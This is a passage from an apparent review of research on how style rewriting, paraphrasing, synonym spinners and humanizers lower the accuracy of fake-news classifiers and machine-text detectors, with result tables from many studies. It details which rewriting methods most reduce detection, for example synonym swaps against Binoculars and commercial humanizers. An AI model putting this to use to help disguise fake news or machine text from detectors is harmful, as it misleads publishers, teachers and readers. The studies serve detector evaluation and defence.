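*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) repeated the restyling test on three somewhat newer models, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all zero-shot. It used the same three collections and four restyled test sets as the earlier study, which pair CNN or The New York Times with the National Enquirer or The Sun, a British tabloid. Averaged over the four sets, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value. On the most damaging set, accuracy was significantly below 50% for all nine combinations of model and collection.

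Singh and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 90% has a gap of 0.30. Restyling increased the calibration error by 0.23 to 0.35 in every combination. This matters because a platform might remove articles automatically when a model's confidence is high and send the others to a person, which only works if confidence is lower when the model is more likely to be wrong.

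LLaMA-3 on LUN shows the effect most clearly. On the original articles, its accuracy was 0.869 and its calibration error 0.016, so its confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. After restyling, its accuracy averaged about 0.49 and its calibration error about 0.34. These figures imply that its average confidence fell from about 0.87 to at most 0.82, so the paper's claim that the models remain "just as confident" is only slightly overstated.

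The researchers also examined each model's provisional answer after each of its 28 or 32 layers, or processing steps. On original articles, the models became overconfident in the upper layers and then reduced their confidence in the last few. On restyled articles, this late correction largely failed.

A second experiment tested tone separately by comparing real and fake training articles with four GPT-3.5 rewrites of each: objective, neutral, sensational and emotionally triggering. The objective and neutral rewrites changed calibration error by between −0.03 and +0.10 and slightly raised accuracy on GossipCop. The sensational and emotionally triggering rewrites increased calibration error by 0.22 to 0.40 and cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original value.

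Singh and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, so the pattern may partly reflect how that model writes sensational articles. They also had no control task, such as naming each article's topic. If the tested models had become equally bad at that task on the sensational versions, the problem would be unusual text in general and would have little to do with judging truth. PolitiFact's test set has only 90 articles, and on GossipCop the models were right only 59 to 62% of the time even before restyling.

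### Disguised fakes or sensationalised real news?

The two studies seem to disagree about which rewrites hurt classification. Wu and colleagues emphasise fake news disguised as the work of a reputable outlet, but Singh and colleagues found sober rewrites nearly harmless and sensational ones damaging. This is partly because the restyled test sets contain both disguised fakes and real news rewritten as tabloid stories, so a combined score can't show which of them caused the drop in performance.

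LLaMA-3's lowest accuracy on LUN was 0.371, or about 557 correct labels on a test set of 750 real and 750 fake articles. Those 557 could all be disguised fakes, all real articles, or any mix of the two. Neither study reports results for each class separately, and Singh and colleagues list this as future work.

The four test sets vary the two disguises independently, so they provide a partial answer. The table shows F1 scores on LUN for a trained classifier and a zero-shot model in the earlier study.

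| Fake articles rewritten as | Real articles rewritten as | RoBERTa | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rewritten | Not rewritten | 0.821 | 0.710 |
| CNN | National Enquirer | 0.525 | 0.326 |
| The New York Times | National Enquirer | 0.536 | 0.330 |
| CNN | The Sun | 0.683 | 0.508 |
| The New York Times | The Sun | 0.695 | 0.513 |

Changing which reputable outlet is imitated makes almost no difference, but changing the tabloid raises RoBERTa's score by 0.16 and LLaMA2's by 0.18. With fakes in CNN's style and real news in The Sun's, the loss shrinks from 0.38 to 0.20, so a large part of the original loss comes from how the real articles are rewritten. Disguising the fakes may still lower scores, since imitations of CNN and The New York Times could be equally good disguises.

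The finding that neutral rewrites are nearly harmless has a similar weakness. A neutral tone may make both real and fake articles look more real, and the two effects can cancel out in the combined accuracy. For example, suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 real and 1,000 fake articles, and rewriting makes it label 100 more of each as real. It would then get 100 more real articles right and 100 more fake articles wrong, so its combined accuracy would not change.

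| | Before | After neutral rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Real articles labelled real | 800 | 950 |
| Fake articles labelled fake | 800 | 650 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The number of fakes that get through has risen from 200 to 350 with no change in accuracy. The possible increase is smaller when a model is already accurate. LLaMA-3 classified 87% of LUN's original test articles correctly, so at most about a quarter of the fakes could start getting through without lowering its accuracy.

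Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, offer more direct evidence that changing an article's tone can shift its label in either direction. They had a language model give articles a positive, negative or neutral tone while keeping the facts, and recorded how the labels changed. Classifiers tended to call neutral articles real and the others fake. This suggests that a neutral rewrite helps a fake article pass, that an emotional one can get a true article flagged, and that both studies found part of the same bias. The result also fits Das and Dodge's suggestion about sentiment, though the paraphrase that passed as real in their example was mildly positive, not neutral.

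The drop also depends on the kind of detector. In *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) rewrote the whole PolitiFact test set in one style at a time, so real and fake articles always had the same style. The table gives the AUROC.

| Style of every article | Trained classifier | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | GPT-4, zero-shot |
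|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| CNN | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| The New York Times | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| The Sun | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| National Enquirer | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

CNN's style hurt the trained classifier most, and the National Enquirer's hurt both zero-shot models most. This helps reconcile the two studies, since most detectors in the first were trained and all those in the second were zero-shot. The test set has only about 155 articles, so small differences between outlets mean little. Making every article look more real by the same amount would not have changed the AUROC, so the restyling must also have blurred differences between real and fake articles.

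### Training a classifier to ignore style

Wu and colleagues' remedy is a classifier called SheepDog, which learns to give an article the same label in any style. GPT-3.5 first rewrites every training article in four tones, two typical of reliable outlets (objective and neutral) and two typical of unreliable ones (sensational and emotionally triggering). SheepDog then trains on the original together with one rewrite of each type. As usual in training, it receives a penalty for labelling the original wrongly. It receives a second penalty if its predictions for the rewrites differ from its prediction for the original. The second penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities p and q are identical and grows as they move apart:

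KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Suppose SheepDog gives the Westerby blogger's story about hidden bridge cracks a 90% chance of being fake, a sensational rewrite 95%, and a neutral rewrite 40%. With the original's probabilities as p, the divergence is 0.02 for the sensational version and 0.55 for the neutral one. Training therefore mostly pushes the neutral version's prediction towards the original's. The classifier can reduce this penalty only by relying less on features that change with the tone.

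SheepDog's third task is to predict why a fake article should be distrusted. For each fake training article, GPT-3.5 picks reasons from a list of four, such as a lack of credible sources, and SheepDog learns to predict them. The researchers removed one component at a time to measure how much each contributed to F1 on articles rewritten in the style of CNN and the National Enquirer.

| | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
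|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 0.762 | 0.710 | 0.525 |
| SheepDog without rewrites | 0.767 | 0.710 | 0.533 |
| SheepDog without reasons | 0.807 | 0.737 | 0.848 |
| SheepDog | 0.810 | 0.745 | 0.856 |
| SheepDog on original articles | 0.884 | 0.758 | 0.930 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from training on rewrites. SheepDog also scored higher than RoBERTa on the original articles, by 0.11 on LUN and by 0.01 to 0.02 on the other two datasets. LUN's test articles come from publishers absent from its training set, so a classifier that ignores house style has an advantage there even without an attack. Restyling still lowered SheepDog's scores by about 0.07 on PolitiFact and LUN. The test may also overstate SheepDog's robustness, since GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and test rewrites.

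A classifier trained on a fixed set of four tones may learn to ignore only those four. Park and colleagues tried to avoid this with AdStyle, a training method that searches for new styles in each round. A language model proposes ways to rewrite the training articles, and the program selects a few that confuse the current classifier, preserve meaning and differ from one another. The classifier then trains on the rewritten articles.

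AdStyle's AUROC on PolitiFact, averaged over the four outlet styles, was 0.940, compared with 0.901 for SheepDog and 0.855 for ordinary training. The gain over SheepDog was much smaller on GossipCop (0.872 against 0.867) and on a set of social media posts about COVID-19 (0.972 against 0.963). The gain was largest when training data were scarce. AdStyle scored 0.783 and SheepDog 0.653 when trained on a tenth of PolitiFact's training articles.

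AdStyle kept its advantage when a different language model, Gemini-Pro, did the restyling, scoring 0.912 on PolitiFact against 0.890 for SheepDog and 0.831 for ordinary training. Summaries written without style instructions lowered the ordinarily trained classifier's score from 0.936 to 0.852, about as much as the outlet styles did. Some of the drop in score in restyling tests may therefore come from having a language model rewrite the article, whatever tone it uses.

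In *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (October 2026), Guo, He and colleagues tested SheepDog's resistance to new tones by having GPT-4o rewrite the test articles to express joy, anger, sadness or happiness. The table gives SheepDog's accuracy.

| Tone | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 75.9% | 92.6% |
| Anger | 84.2% | 76.0% | 88.4% |
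| Sadness | 79.9% | 76.0% | 86.7% |
| Joy | 76.1% | 75.1% | 85.9% |
| Happiness | 71.7% | 74.7% | 87.4% |

On PolitiFact and LUN, angry rewrites reduced classification performance the least, perhaps because anger is closest to the alarming tones in SheepDog's training, while cheerful political news would have resembled that training less. The PolitiFact results for joy and happiness differ by more than four points even though the two emotions are nearly the same, which suggests how unstable figures from 90 articles are.

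Guo and colleagues' own classifier adds background text that GPT-4o writes about each article. It did better than SheepDog in ten of the twelve emotional tests, by at most four points. But GPT-4o wrote the background from the original article, and someone running a real filter would have only the rewritten copy.

Tahmasebi and colleagues' system, AdSent, uses a paraphraser to give every article a neutral tone before classifying it, both in training and in use. They report better accuracy than competing methods on both original and altered articles. However, if the paraphraser changes a number or a quotation, the classifier will judge a claim that the article never made.

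### Style is weak evidence of truth

Training of this kind removes a misleading clue but doesn't teach a classifier to tell true claims from false ones. Schuster and colleagues reported that their classifier distinguished true from false additions to news stories with 71% accuracy, but even that figure probably overstates what it learned from style. False additions tended to be longer, and a rule based on length alone was right 56% of the time. On false additions of ten words or fewer, the classifier's accuracy was 62%.

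Two volunteers also classified about 100 of the additions. One had only the article and reached an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the classifier's 0.71. The other could consult outside sources and reached 0.84. The comparison is rough, with only one person in each condition, but it suggests that checking claims against evidence helps more than reading the text more closely.

Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019) do give separate results for real and fake news in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran 6,335 unaltered articles through Fakebox, a detector that judged whether an article was written like real news. Excluding inconclusive results, Fakebox flagged 56% of the real articles and passed 20% of the fake ones. Many of the real articles it flagged were not written in a journalistic style.

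The researchers then changed facts by hand in real articles that Fakebox had accepted. Replacing "Walmart" with "Apple" throughout a story lowered its score by 0.0073 on a scale from 0 to 1. Swapping the people in a sentence, so that a gangster shot a policeman instead of the reverse, didn't change the score. Fakebox is an old system and the paper doesn't show how accurate current detectors are, but one would expect the same errors from any classifier that judges only style. Such a classifier could reject the reporter's true account of the Westerby vote because a spinner had made it clumsy, and accept a well-written lie about the bridge.

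### SpinBot and the missing test of spinners

One fake-news system, *SGG*, uses the commercial spinner SpinBot to detect fake news rather than hide it. It compares an article with its spun copy and assumes that the distance between them will reveal a fake. An unscholarly writer's article should be far from its "scholarly" spun copy, while an article already spun with SpinBot should be very close to its new copy. Real news should fall in between.

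Neither part of this is convincing. How much a synonym spinner changes a text depends largely on how many of the text's words are in its dictionary, and it can replace ordinary words as easily in a true report as in a false one. A second spin would also replace many of the words the first spin introduced.

The paper never compares the system's accuracy with and without the spun copies, so its experiments don't test the assumption. Its results suggest that the copies added little. On FakeNewsAMT, a collection of 480 articles, the full set of 337 features gave 95% accuracy, while 19 features from the writing checker Grammarly gave 96% on their own. The paper reports calculating features for both versions of each article, but it lists exactly 19 Grammarly measurements for a single article, so two versions should have given 38. The best result may not have used SpinBot at all.

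Those 19 measurements include a plagiarism score, which could more simply explain the high accuracy. In the paper's sample pair, the real article scores 90 for plagiarism and the fake one 0. The real articles in FakeNewsAMT came from news websites, where a plagiarism checker can find them, while crowd workers wrote the fakes for the collection. The classifier may have learned which articles were already online. On a second collection of 500 celebrity stories, where real and fake stories alike came from the web, a classifier using the Grammarly features was right only 63% of the time. The full system trained on FakeNewsAMT was right on 56% of the celebrity stories, compared with 50% for guessing.

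This leaves very little evidence about commercial spinners and fake news. The paraphrasing and restyling studies described above all used language models for rewriting, and *SGG* did not measure whether spinning changes a classifier's output. Researchers have tested classifiers on text from SpinBot and SpinnerChief, for example in *A Cohesive Distillation Architecture for Neural Language Models* (2023), but the task was to recognise spun text, not false news.

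Results for paraphrasers are a poor substitute for tests of spinners. A spinner changes fewer words than most paraphrasers and leaves sentence structure alone, which should reduce accuracy less, but its odd synonyms might look like signs of an unreliable source. Verma's word-based classifier still worked well without its thousand most predictive words, so untargeted swaps may need to be extensive to have much effect on a classifier of that kind. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) found in *Know Thine Enemy* that deliberately chosen word replacements can change the output of several kinds of misinformation classifier. An ordinary spinner picks synonyms without using the classifier's output, so that finding can't be used to estimate how often spun fake news would evade detection.

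## How far machine-text detection falls after rewriting

Researchers have tested machine-text detectors on rewritten text far more often than they have tested fake-news classifiers, and the results vary more. In one test, rewriting lowered a detector's detection rate by 53 percentage points, while in another it raised a different detector's rate by 23 points. Much depends on whether the program swapped single words or reworded whole passages, and on which detector was used.

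### Synonym swaps and paraphrases of the same texts

Dugan and colleagues made the most direct comparison in their 2024 benchmark, RAID, because they applied both kinds of rewriting to the same machine-written texts. Eleven models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, wrote the originals, which included news articles, recipes and poems. The paraphrases came from DIPPER, a research model that rewrites several sentences at a time.

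To make the synonym versions, a program blanked out each token in turn and took BERT's 20 most likely words for the gap. It rejected words that were a different part of speech from the original or too far from it in meaning, then made the swaps to which BERT gave the highest probability. A simple dictionary spinner doesn't check context, so each of its swaps would probably disturb the word probabilities more.

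The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts that each detector caught at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Original | Paraphrased | Synonyms swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on GPT-2 text | 56.7 | 72.9 | 79.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, trained on GPT-2 text | 59.1 | 68.9 | 71.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, trained on ChatGPT text | 44.8 | 49.2 | 39.6 |
| RADAR (trained against a paraphraser) | 70.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
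| GLTR (word probabilities) | 62.6 | 47.2 | 31.2 |
| LLMDet (word probabilities) | 35.0 | 28.5 | 27.3 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (word probabilities) | 73.6 | 71.8 | 34.0 |
| Binoculars (word probabilities) | 79.6 | 80.3 | 43.5 |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 66.5 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| Originality (commercial) | 85.0 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| Winston (commercial) | 71.0 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| ZeroGPT (commercial) | 65.5 | 46.7 | 18.8 |
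| Average | 64.2 | 62.2 | 52.8 |

On average, paraphrasing lowered detection by two points and synonym swaps lowered it by eleven. The difference was much larger for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. Paraphrasing changed their results by less than two points, but both caught about half as many texts after synonym swaps, because an unexpected word lowers the probability they measure. Winston's detection, by contrast, fell more after paraphrasing than after synonym swaps.

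The ZeroGPT row isn't comparable with the others because the detector has a high false-positive rate. At the thresholds the researchers chose, it flagged 29% of human-written news articles and 48% of human-written Wikipedia articles as machine text. It still detected fewer than one in five machine texts after the swaps.

Both kinds of rewriting helped the two detectors trained on GPT-2 text. Dugan and colleagues point out that GPT-2, RoBERTa, BERT and the model underlying DIPPER come from the same period and were trained on similar data. Rewriting with these older tools may therefore have made text from newer models look more like the detectors' training examples. Originality gained nearly 12 points, but its training data are secret, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies.

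The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers ran the commercial detectors in January 2024 and all the generators dated from 2023 or earlier.

*Stumbling Blocks*, also from 2024, compared the two kinds of rewriting at equal strength. Wang and colleagues had GPT-J, an open model, continue human news articles from their first 20 tokens. They then rewrote the results by several methods, including substituting synonyms, paraphrasing one sentence at a time and paraphrasing whole texts with DIPPER. Some synonyms came from a fixed dictionary, as in a classic spinner, and others from a language model that used the context. The researchers applied each method at several strengths and measured how similar the rewritten text was to the original.

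For the same loss of similarity to the original text, synonym swaps reduced detection more than sentence-level paraphrasing did. They pushed the AUROC of some probability-based detectors close to zero, meaning these detectors rated almost every altered machine text as more human than the real human texts. The detectors' scores still separated the two groups, but in reverse order.

The paper also gives each detector's average AUROC across all the paraphrasing methods, including synonym swaps, as a percentage of its original AUROC. The last column below converts that percentage back to an AUROC.

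| Detector | AUROC before | Average AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on GPT-2 text | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa, trained on ChatGPT text | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| DeBERTa, trained on GPT-J text | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| DetectGPT | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Average log-rank of tokens | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Average token probability | 0.84 | 0.47 |

After rewriting, the probability-based detectors did about as well as guessing, even though they had the advantage of using the model that wrote the texts. Someone checking an article from the web could rarely identify that model. DeBERTa's performance fell more than that of the two RoBERTa detectors, even though it had been trained on the same generator's output. Its AUROC of 0.92 before rewriting was misleading, because it caught only 5.4% of the machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate.

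For some trained detectors, AUROC fell at first and then recovered as the rewriting got heavier. Wang and colleagues suspect that the paraphraser's own machine-like traces had by then replaced those of the original model. This would also explain why paraphrasing raised some detection rates in RAID.

According to Perrone and Romano, a 2023 study by Weber-Wulff and colleagues found that machine translation and other ways of disguising text strongly affected the reliability of publicly available detection tools.

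### Human text that a model has reworded

In ARB, a July 2026 benchmark by Perrone and Romano, two detectors caught 91 to 94% of one kind of machine text and only 15 to 31% of another. Perrone and Romano measured the effect of paraphrasing machine-written text separately and found it to be much smaller than this gap.

Perrone and Romano started with 1,800 human texts, divided equally among BBC news articles, short stories from Reddit and general web pages. For every human text, each of four open models (3 to 9 billion parameters) wrote a new text on the same topic, reworded that new text, and reworded the human original. The table shows the percentage each detector caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

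| Detector | Model's own text | Model's own text, reworded | Human text, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2 | 78.3 | 30.8 |
| Binoculars | 93.5 | 83.0 | 15.1 |
| RADAR | 66.8 | 64.6 | 12.2 |
| RoBERTa-Defense | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| BERT-Defense | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

When a model reworded text it had written itself, as someone might have it do to hide a chatbot's essay, detection by Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars fell by 10 to 13 points. The low detection rates of 15 to 31% are for text that a person wrote and a model then reworded. In the Westerby example, an accurate machine summary of the council minutes would still be fairly easy to detect after the same model reworded it, but the local reporter's account of the vote would usually pass as human after a single rewording.

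The detector's failure to flag reworded human text may suit a teacher who allows students to polish their own drafts with a chatbot, but it is a problem for a publisher looking for stolen news, because a site can produce such text by running a reporter's article through a paraphraser. For Binoculars, the drop in detection from the model's own text to reworded human text was particularly large on news articles and web pages.

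The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because rewording changed the human texts much more than the machine texts. The edit distance, as a share of tokens, was 0.60 for the human texts and 0.35 for the machine texts. Perrone and Romano therefore warn against attributing the whole difference in detection to who wrote the original.

A heavier second pass might have hidden the machine texts better, so the 10 to 13 points may be an underestimate. But the human texts started out looking human, so more machine rewording would probably make them easier to flag. Length can't explain the gap either, since the reworded machine texts were the shortest of all, averaging 210 words compared with 227 for the reworded human texts.

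The low rates for reworded human text roughly match those in Shill and Nandi's smaller study. But all four models in ARB were small, and the largest commercial models might give different results.

### When light rewriting makes text easier to detect

In *Detecting the Machine*, published in March 2026, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla report that light rewriting made machine text easier to detect. They tested five detectors, all trained to tell ChatGPT's answers from human ones in a question-and-answer collection called HC3. They took 200 machine-written answers from HC3 and 200 from ELI5, a collection based on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters lightly reworded each answer, then rewrote the result more heavily. The researchers tested each set of machine answers against the same 200 human answers from its collection.

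The table gives the AUROC.

| Detector | HC3: original | Light | Heavy | ELI5: original | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.879 | 0.953 | 0.995 | 0.899 |
| RoBERTa | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.970 | 0.876 |
| ELECTRA | 0.942 | 0.965 | 0.857 | 0.954 | 0.985 | 0.897 |
| DistilBERT | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.857 | 0.946 | 0.952 | 0.871 |
| DeBERTa | 0.885 | 0.923 | 0.900 | 0.525 | 0.594 | 0.589 |

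Light rewriting raised the score in nine of ten cases. Baidya and colleagues suggest that the small rewriting model added its own machine patterns to those already in the text. DistilBERT's score on HC3 fell by 0.04, although the paper says light rewriting raised scores "without exception".

The gain was small in practice. On HC3, four of the five detectors scored every machine answer above 0.5 both before and after the rewriting. The AUROC rose only because the machine answers ranked slightly higher relative to human answers that had also scored high. The clearest practical improvement was on ELI5, where BERT flagged 99.5% of machine answers after the rewriting, up from 93%.

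Baidya and colleagues tested the rewritten texts only at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, so detection at a strict threshold may even have fallen. In Shill and Nandi's study, it fell even as paraphrasing raised the AUROC.

Heavy rewriting lowered most scores. DistilBERT lost the most, flagging 99.5% of the original HC3 answers and 67.5% of the heavily rewritten ones. DeBERTa scored higher after heavy rewriting than on the originals in both collections, but the increase on ELI5 means little because DeBERTa was close to guessing there throughout. It flagged 91.5% of the heavily rewritten ELI5 answers, but the human answers had an average score of 0.85, so at least 70% of them must also have scored above 0.5.

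Shportko and Verbitsky tested whether combining detectors makes them harder to fool. They used three detectors: Binoculars, a trained RoBERTa detector, and their own detector based on five stylistic features. They combined the outputs using a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. To test the combinations, they ran 201 machine texts through one commercial humanizer and mixed the results with 201 human texts.

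| Detector | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| All three combined | 0.806 | 0.672 |
| Style features and Binoculars | 0.804 | 0.634 |
| RoBERTa | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 |
| Style features | 0.721 | 0.668 |

The paper concludes that detectors trade performance against resilience, since Binoculars and the combinations containing it lost the most. But the full combination still had the highest score after the attack, just ahead of the style features, so a user who chose the most "resilient" detector would have gained nothing. The paper also says that RoBERTa showed almost no degradation, although its F1 fell by 0.10.

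A more serious problem is that all the final scores are low. On a set that is half human and half machine, a detector that flags every text as machine-written has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. If the paper reports F1 for the machine-written class, as is usual, none of these detectors clearly beat that score. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the earlier scores seem to come from the full test collection and the later ones from only these 402 texts.

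### Humanizers

Commercial humanizers generally reduce detection more than a single pass through a research paraphraser does. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour and colleagues audited 19 such tools, found that many detectors performed poorly on the output, and trained a new detector on humanized text in response.

Bao and colleagues built a larger test for *Triospect* (June 2026). Six language models wrote student essays, stories, news articles and introductions to research papers, and the researchers then had these humanized in three ways. Five people edited 250 texts by hand, three commercial tools rewrote 765, and language models with rewriting instructions did most of the rest. The table compares the detectors' results on the machine texts before and after humanizing, using the same human texts for comparison both times.

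| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | Caught before, at 1% false positives | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.913 | 0.627 | 81% | 31% |
| Binoculars | 0.916 | 0.629 | 83% | 30% |
| RADAR | 0.838 | 0.729 | 5% | 3% |
| ImBD (trained on machine-reworded text) | 0.962 | 0.821 | 85% | 34% |
| Raidar | 0.929 | 0.911 | 77% | 41% |
| Triospect, using Fast-DetectGPT | 0.960 | 0.850 | 84% | 44% |

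Every detector in the table performed worse after rewriting, and the best caught fewer than half of the humanized texts at the strict threshold. The commercial rewriting tools caused most of the decline. Fast-DetectGPT often failed on their output but still identified the hand-edited texts with high accuracy, although the editors had been told to change more than half of each text. The editors may have left more of the model's sentences intact than the instruction implies, or their changes may have been less effective at evading detection than a machine's.

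Raidar has a language model rewrite a text and measures how much it changes, since models tend to alter machine-written text less than human writing. Its AUROC barely fell when the machine texts were humanized. But when the researchers pooled the original and humanized machine texts and doubled the number of human texts, Raidar caught only 19% of the machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate, less than in either separate test. This result is unstable because, at such a low false-positive rate, a few unusual human texts can determine the threshold.

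Triospect, the researchers' own method, is based on the assumption that humanizers change how a text is written more than what it is about. A language model makes one simplified copy of the text that keeps the content, and another that keeps the style but replaces the content. An ordinary detector scores the original and both copies, and a statistical model fitted to known human and machine texts combines the three scores.

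Triospect raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on humanized text by 0.22 and its detection rate by 13 points. With Binoculars as the underlying detector, the AUROC rose by almost as much, but the detection rate rose by only five points, from 30% to 35%. Most of that improvement was therefore at thresholds that would flag more human writers. On a sample from RAID, Triospect improved detection after nearly every kind of alteration, with synonym swaps among the exceptions.

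Results from commercial detectors vary even more from one humanizer to another. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) used a leaderboard on which seven commercial detectors score the output of the 11 humanizers by the probability that a person wrote it. Averaged over the seven detectors, the scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.96. Two humanizers scored below 0.2, so they mostly failed to evade detection, and the other nine scored 0.60 or more.

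These averages can't be turned into detection rates. A score of 0.6 could mean that all seven detectors gave intermediate scores or that four were completely fooled and the other three were not. The leaderboard also has no human-written texts in the same genres, so the detectors' false-positive rate can't be determined.

Wang and colleagues compared 92 human-written passages from US government news and speeches with two kinds of machine rewrite. Language models told to imitate stereotypical machine prose rewrote the passages to produce the "drafts", and a free humanizer model then rewrote the drafts. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind from the originals, and the share caught at a 5% false-positive rate.

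| Detector | AUROC, drafts | AUROC, humanized | Drafts caught | Humanized caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.943 | 0.864 | 72.8% | 56.5% |
| RADAR | 0.717 | 0.650 | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.567 | 0.688 | 7.6% | 20.1% |
| Binoculars | 0.543 | 0.654 | 5.4% | 8.2% |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 text | 0.435 | 0.661 | 4.3% | 19.6% |

Humanizing made the text easier for three of the five detectors to catch. The improvement had little practical value for Binoculars, which caught 8.2% of the texts when flagging at random would catch 5%. Its poor result on the drafts fits the findings from ARB, because these drafts were also human texts that a model had reworded. The humanizer may have replaced the drafts' abstract, heavily hedged wording with more predictable sentences, but the researchers say they don't know why detection improved.

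On the 38 passages whose drafts came from 2026 models, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39. They tended to rate the machine drafts as more human than the human originals. Wang and colleagues suspected that differences in layout were the cause, so they removed all the line breaks. This lowered the two scores further, to 0.31 and 0.30, but it raised RADAR's AUROC on the humanized texts from 0.65 to 0.72.

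Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to set answers, did much better than the other four without special training for this task, using a single question about who had produced the text. But at a cut-off of 0.5, it also labelled 24% of the human originals as machine-written. Its advantage may not hold for other kinds of writing, since Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did about as well in a pilot test of 30 texts that included output from commercial humanizers.

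Jev and the commercial detectors scored some of the same texts very differently. The commercial detectors gave one humanizer's output an average human score of 0.96, while Jev gave it an average machine probability of 0.86. Jev may be better at detecting that tool's output, or it may just be more likely to label any text as machine-written. There is no way to tell which without comparable human texts.

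### Why the results disagree

Most of these studies include Binoculars, usually with the same pair of Falcon models, so comparing its results across studies shows how much they can vary when the detector stays the same.

| Study | Machine text and rewriting tool | False-positive rate | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dugan and colleagues | Text by 11 models, DIPPER | 5% | 79.6% | 80.3% |
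| Dugan and colleagues | The same text, synonym swaps | 5% | 79.6% | 43.5% |
| Shill and Nandi | Benchmark text, one paraphraser | 1% | 74% | 68% |
| Perrone and Romano | Text by four small models, the same model again | 1% | 93.5% | 83.0% |
| Bao and colleagues | Text by six models, humanizers and human editors | 1% | 83% | 30% |
| Wang and colleagues | Machine-styled government texts, a free humanizer | 5% | 5.4% | 8.2% |

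How far detection falls depends a good deal on the rewriting tool. The results for DIPPER and the synonym program differ by 37 points on the same RAID texts at the same false-positive rate. A study that tests one paraphraser therefore can't establish how a detector handles paraphrasing in general.

The model that generated the text matters at least as much. At a 5% false-positive rate, Binoculars detected 99.6% of ChatGPT's unaltered text in RAID but only 45.2% of text from MPT, an open model. In *Triospect*'s pooled set of original and humanized texts, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.49 on text originally generated by GPT-4o and between 0.72 and 0.78 on text from the other five models.

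Part of the difference between generators may come from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. In RAID, Binoculars caught 91.7% of text from the chat version of Mistral and 62.3% from the base version, which lacks this training. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that two commercial detectors also often classified text from base models as human. This suggests that the detectors respond more to traces of chatbot training and the surrounding context than to machine authorship.

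Thresholds cause further disagreement. Many detectors report a score between 0 and 1, but 0.5 is not a reliable dividing line. At that threshold in RAID, GPTZero flagged none of the human texts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23% and GLTR flagged 99%. A published threshold may not suit new material either. Binoculars flagged almost no machine text when Wang and colleagues tried its official threshold on their government texts and humanized samples during development. They then set thresholds using the human passages from the test itself, which allows a fair comparison between detectors but isn't possible for someone checking a text of unknown origin.

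Short texts give a detector less evidence. Shportko and Verbitsky used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much Binoculars' scores differed between human and machine writing. The divergence rose from 0.04 when Binoculars read 32 tokens to 0.28 when it read 512, with little further gain beyond that. A social media post or a news brief is therefore harder to judge than a full article, and a rewriting tool may lower detection just by shortening the text.

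Differences between kinds of writing other than length also affect detection. In *Triospect*'s collection, Fast-DetectGPT did best on student essays, with an AUROC of 0.86, although these were much shorter than the research introductions, on which it scored 0.76. It scored 0.73 on the news articles, which averaged 148 words. In RAID, RADAR caught 88% of machine-written news but only 14% of machine-written film reviews.

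Detectors trained on similar rewrites also do better. RADAR was trained to recognise the output of a paraphraser that was itself being trained to evade it, and in RAID it lost less than four points to either kind of rewriting. ImBD, which was trained on machine-reworded text, had an AUROC of 0.82 on *Triospect*'s humanized texts, compared with 0.63 for Fast-DetectGPT.

At a 1% false-positive rate, however, that training made much less difference. ImBD caught 34% of the humanized texts and Fast-DetectGPT 31%, while RADAR caught 3%. A detector that does well on one tool's rewrites may also do poorly on rewrites from tools it wasn't trained on. To help account for this, RAID's public leaderboard separately lists detectors whose developers say they trained them on RAID's texts, which include DIPPER's paraphrases.

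## Recognising that a text has been through a rewriting tool

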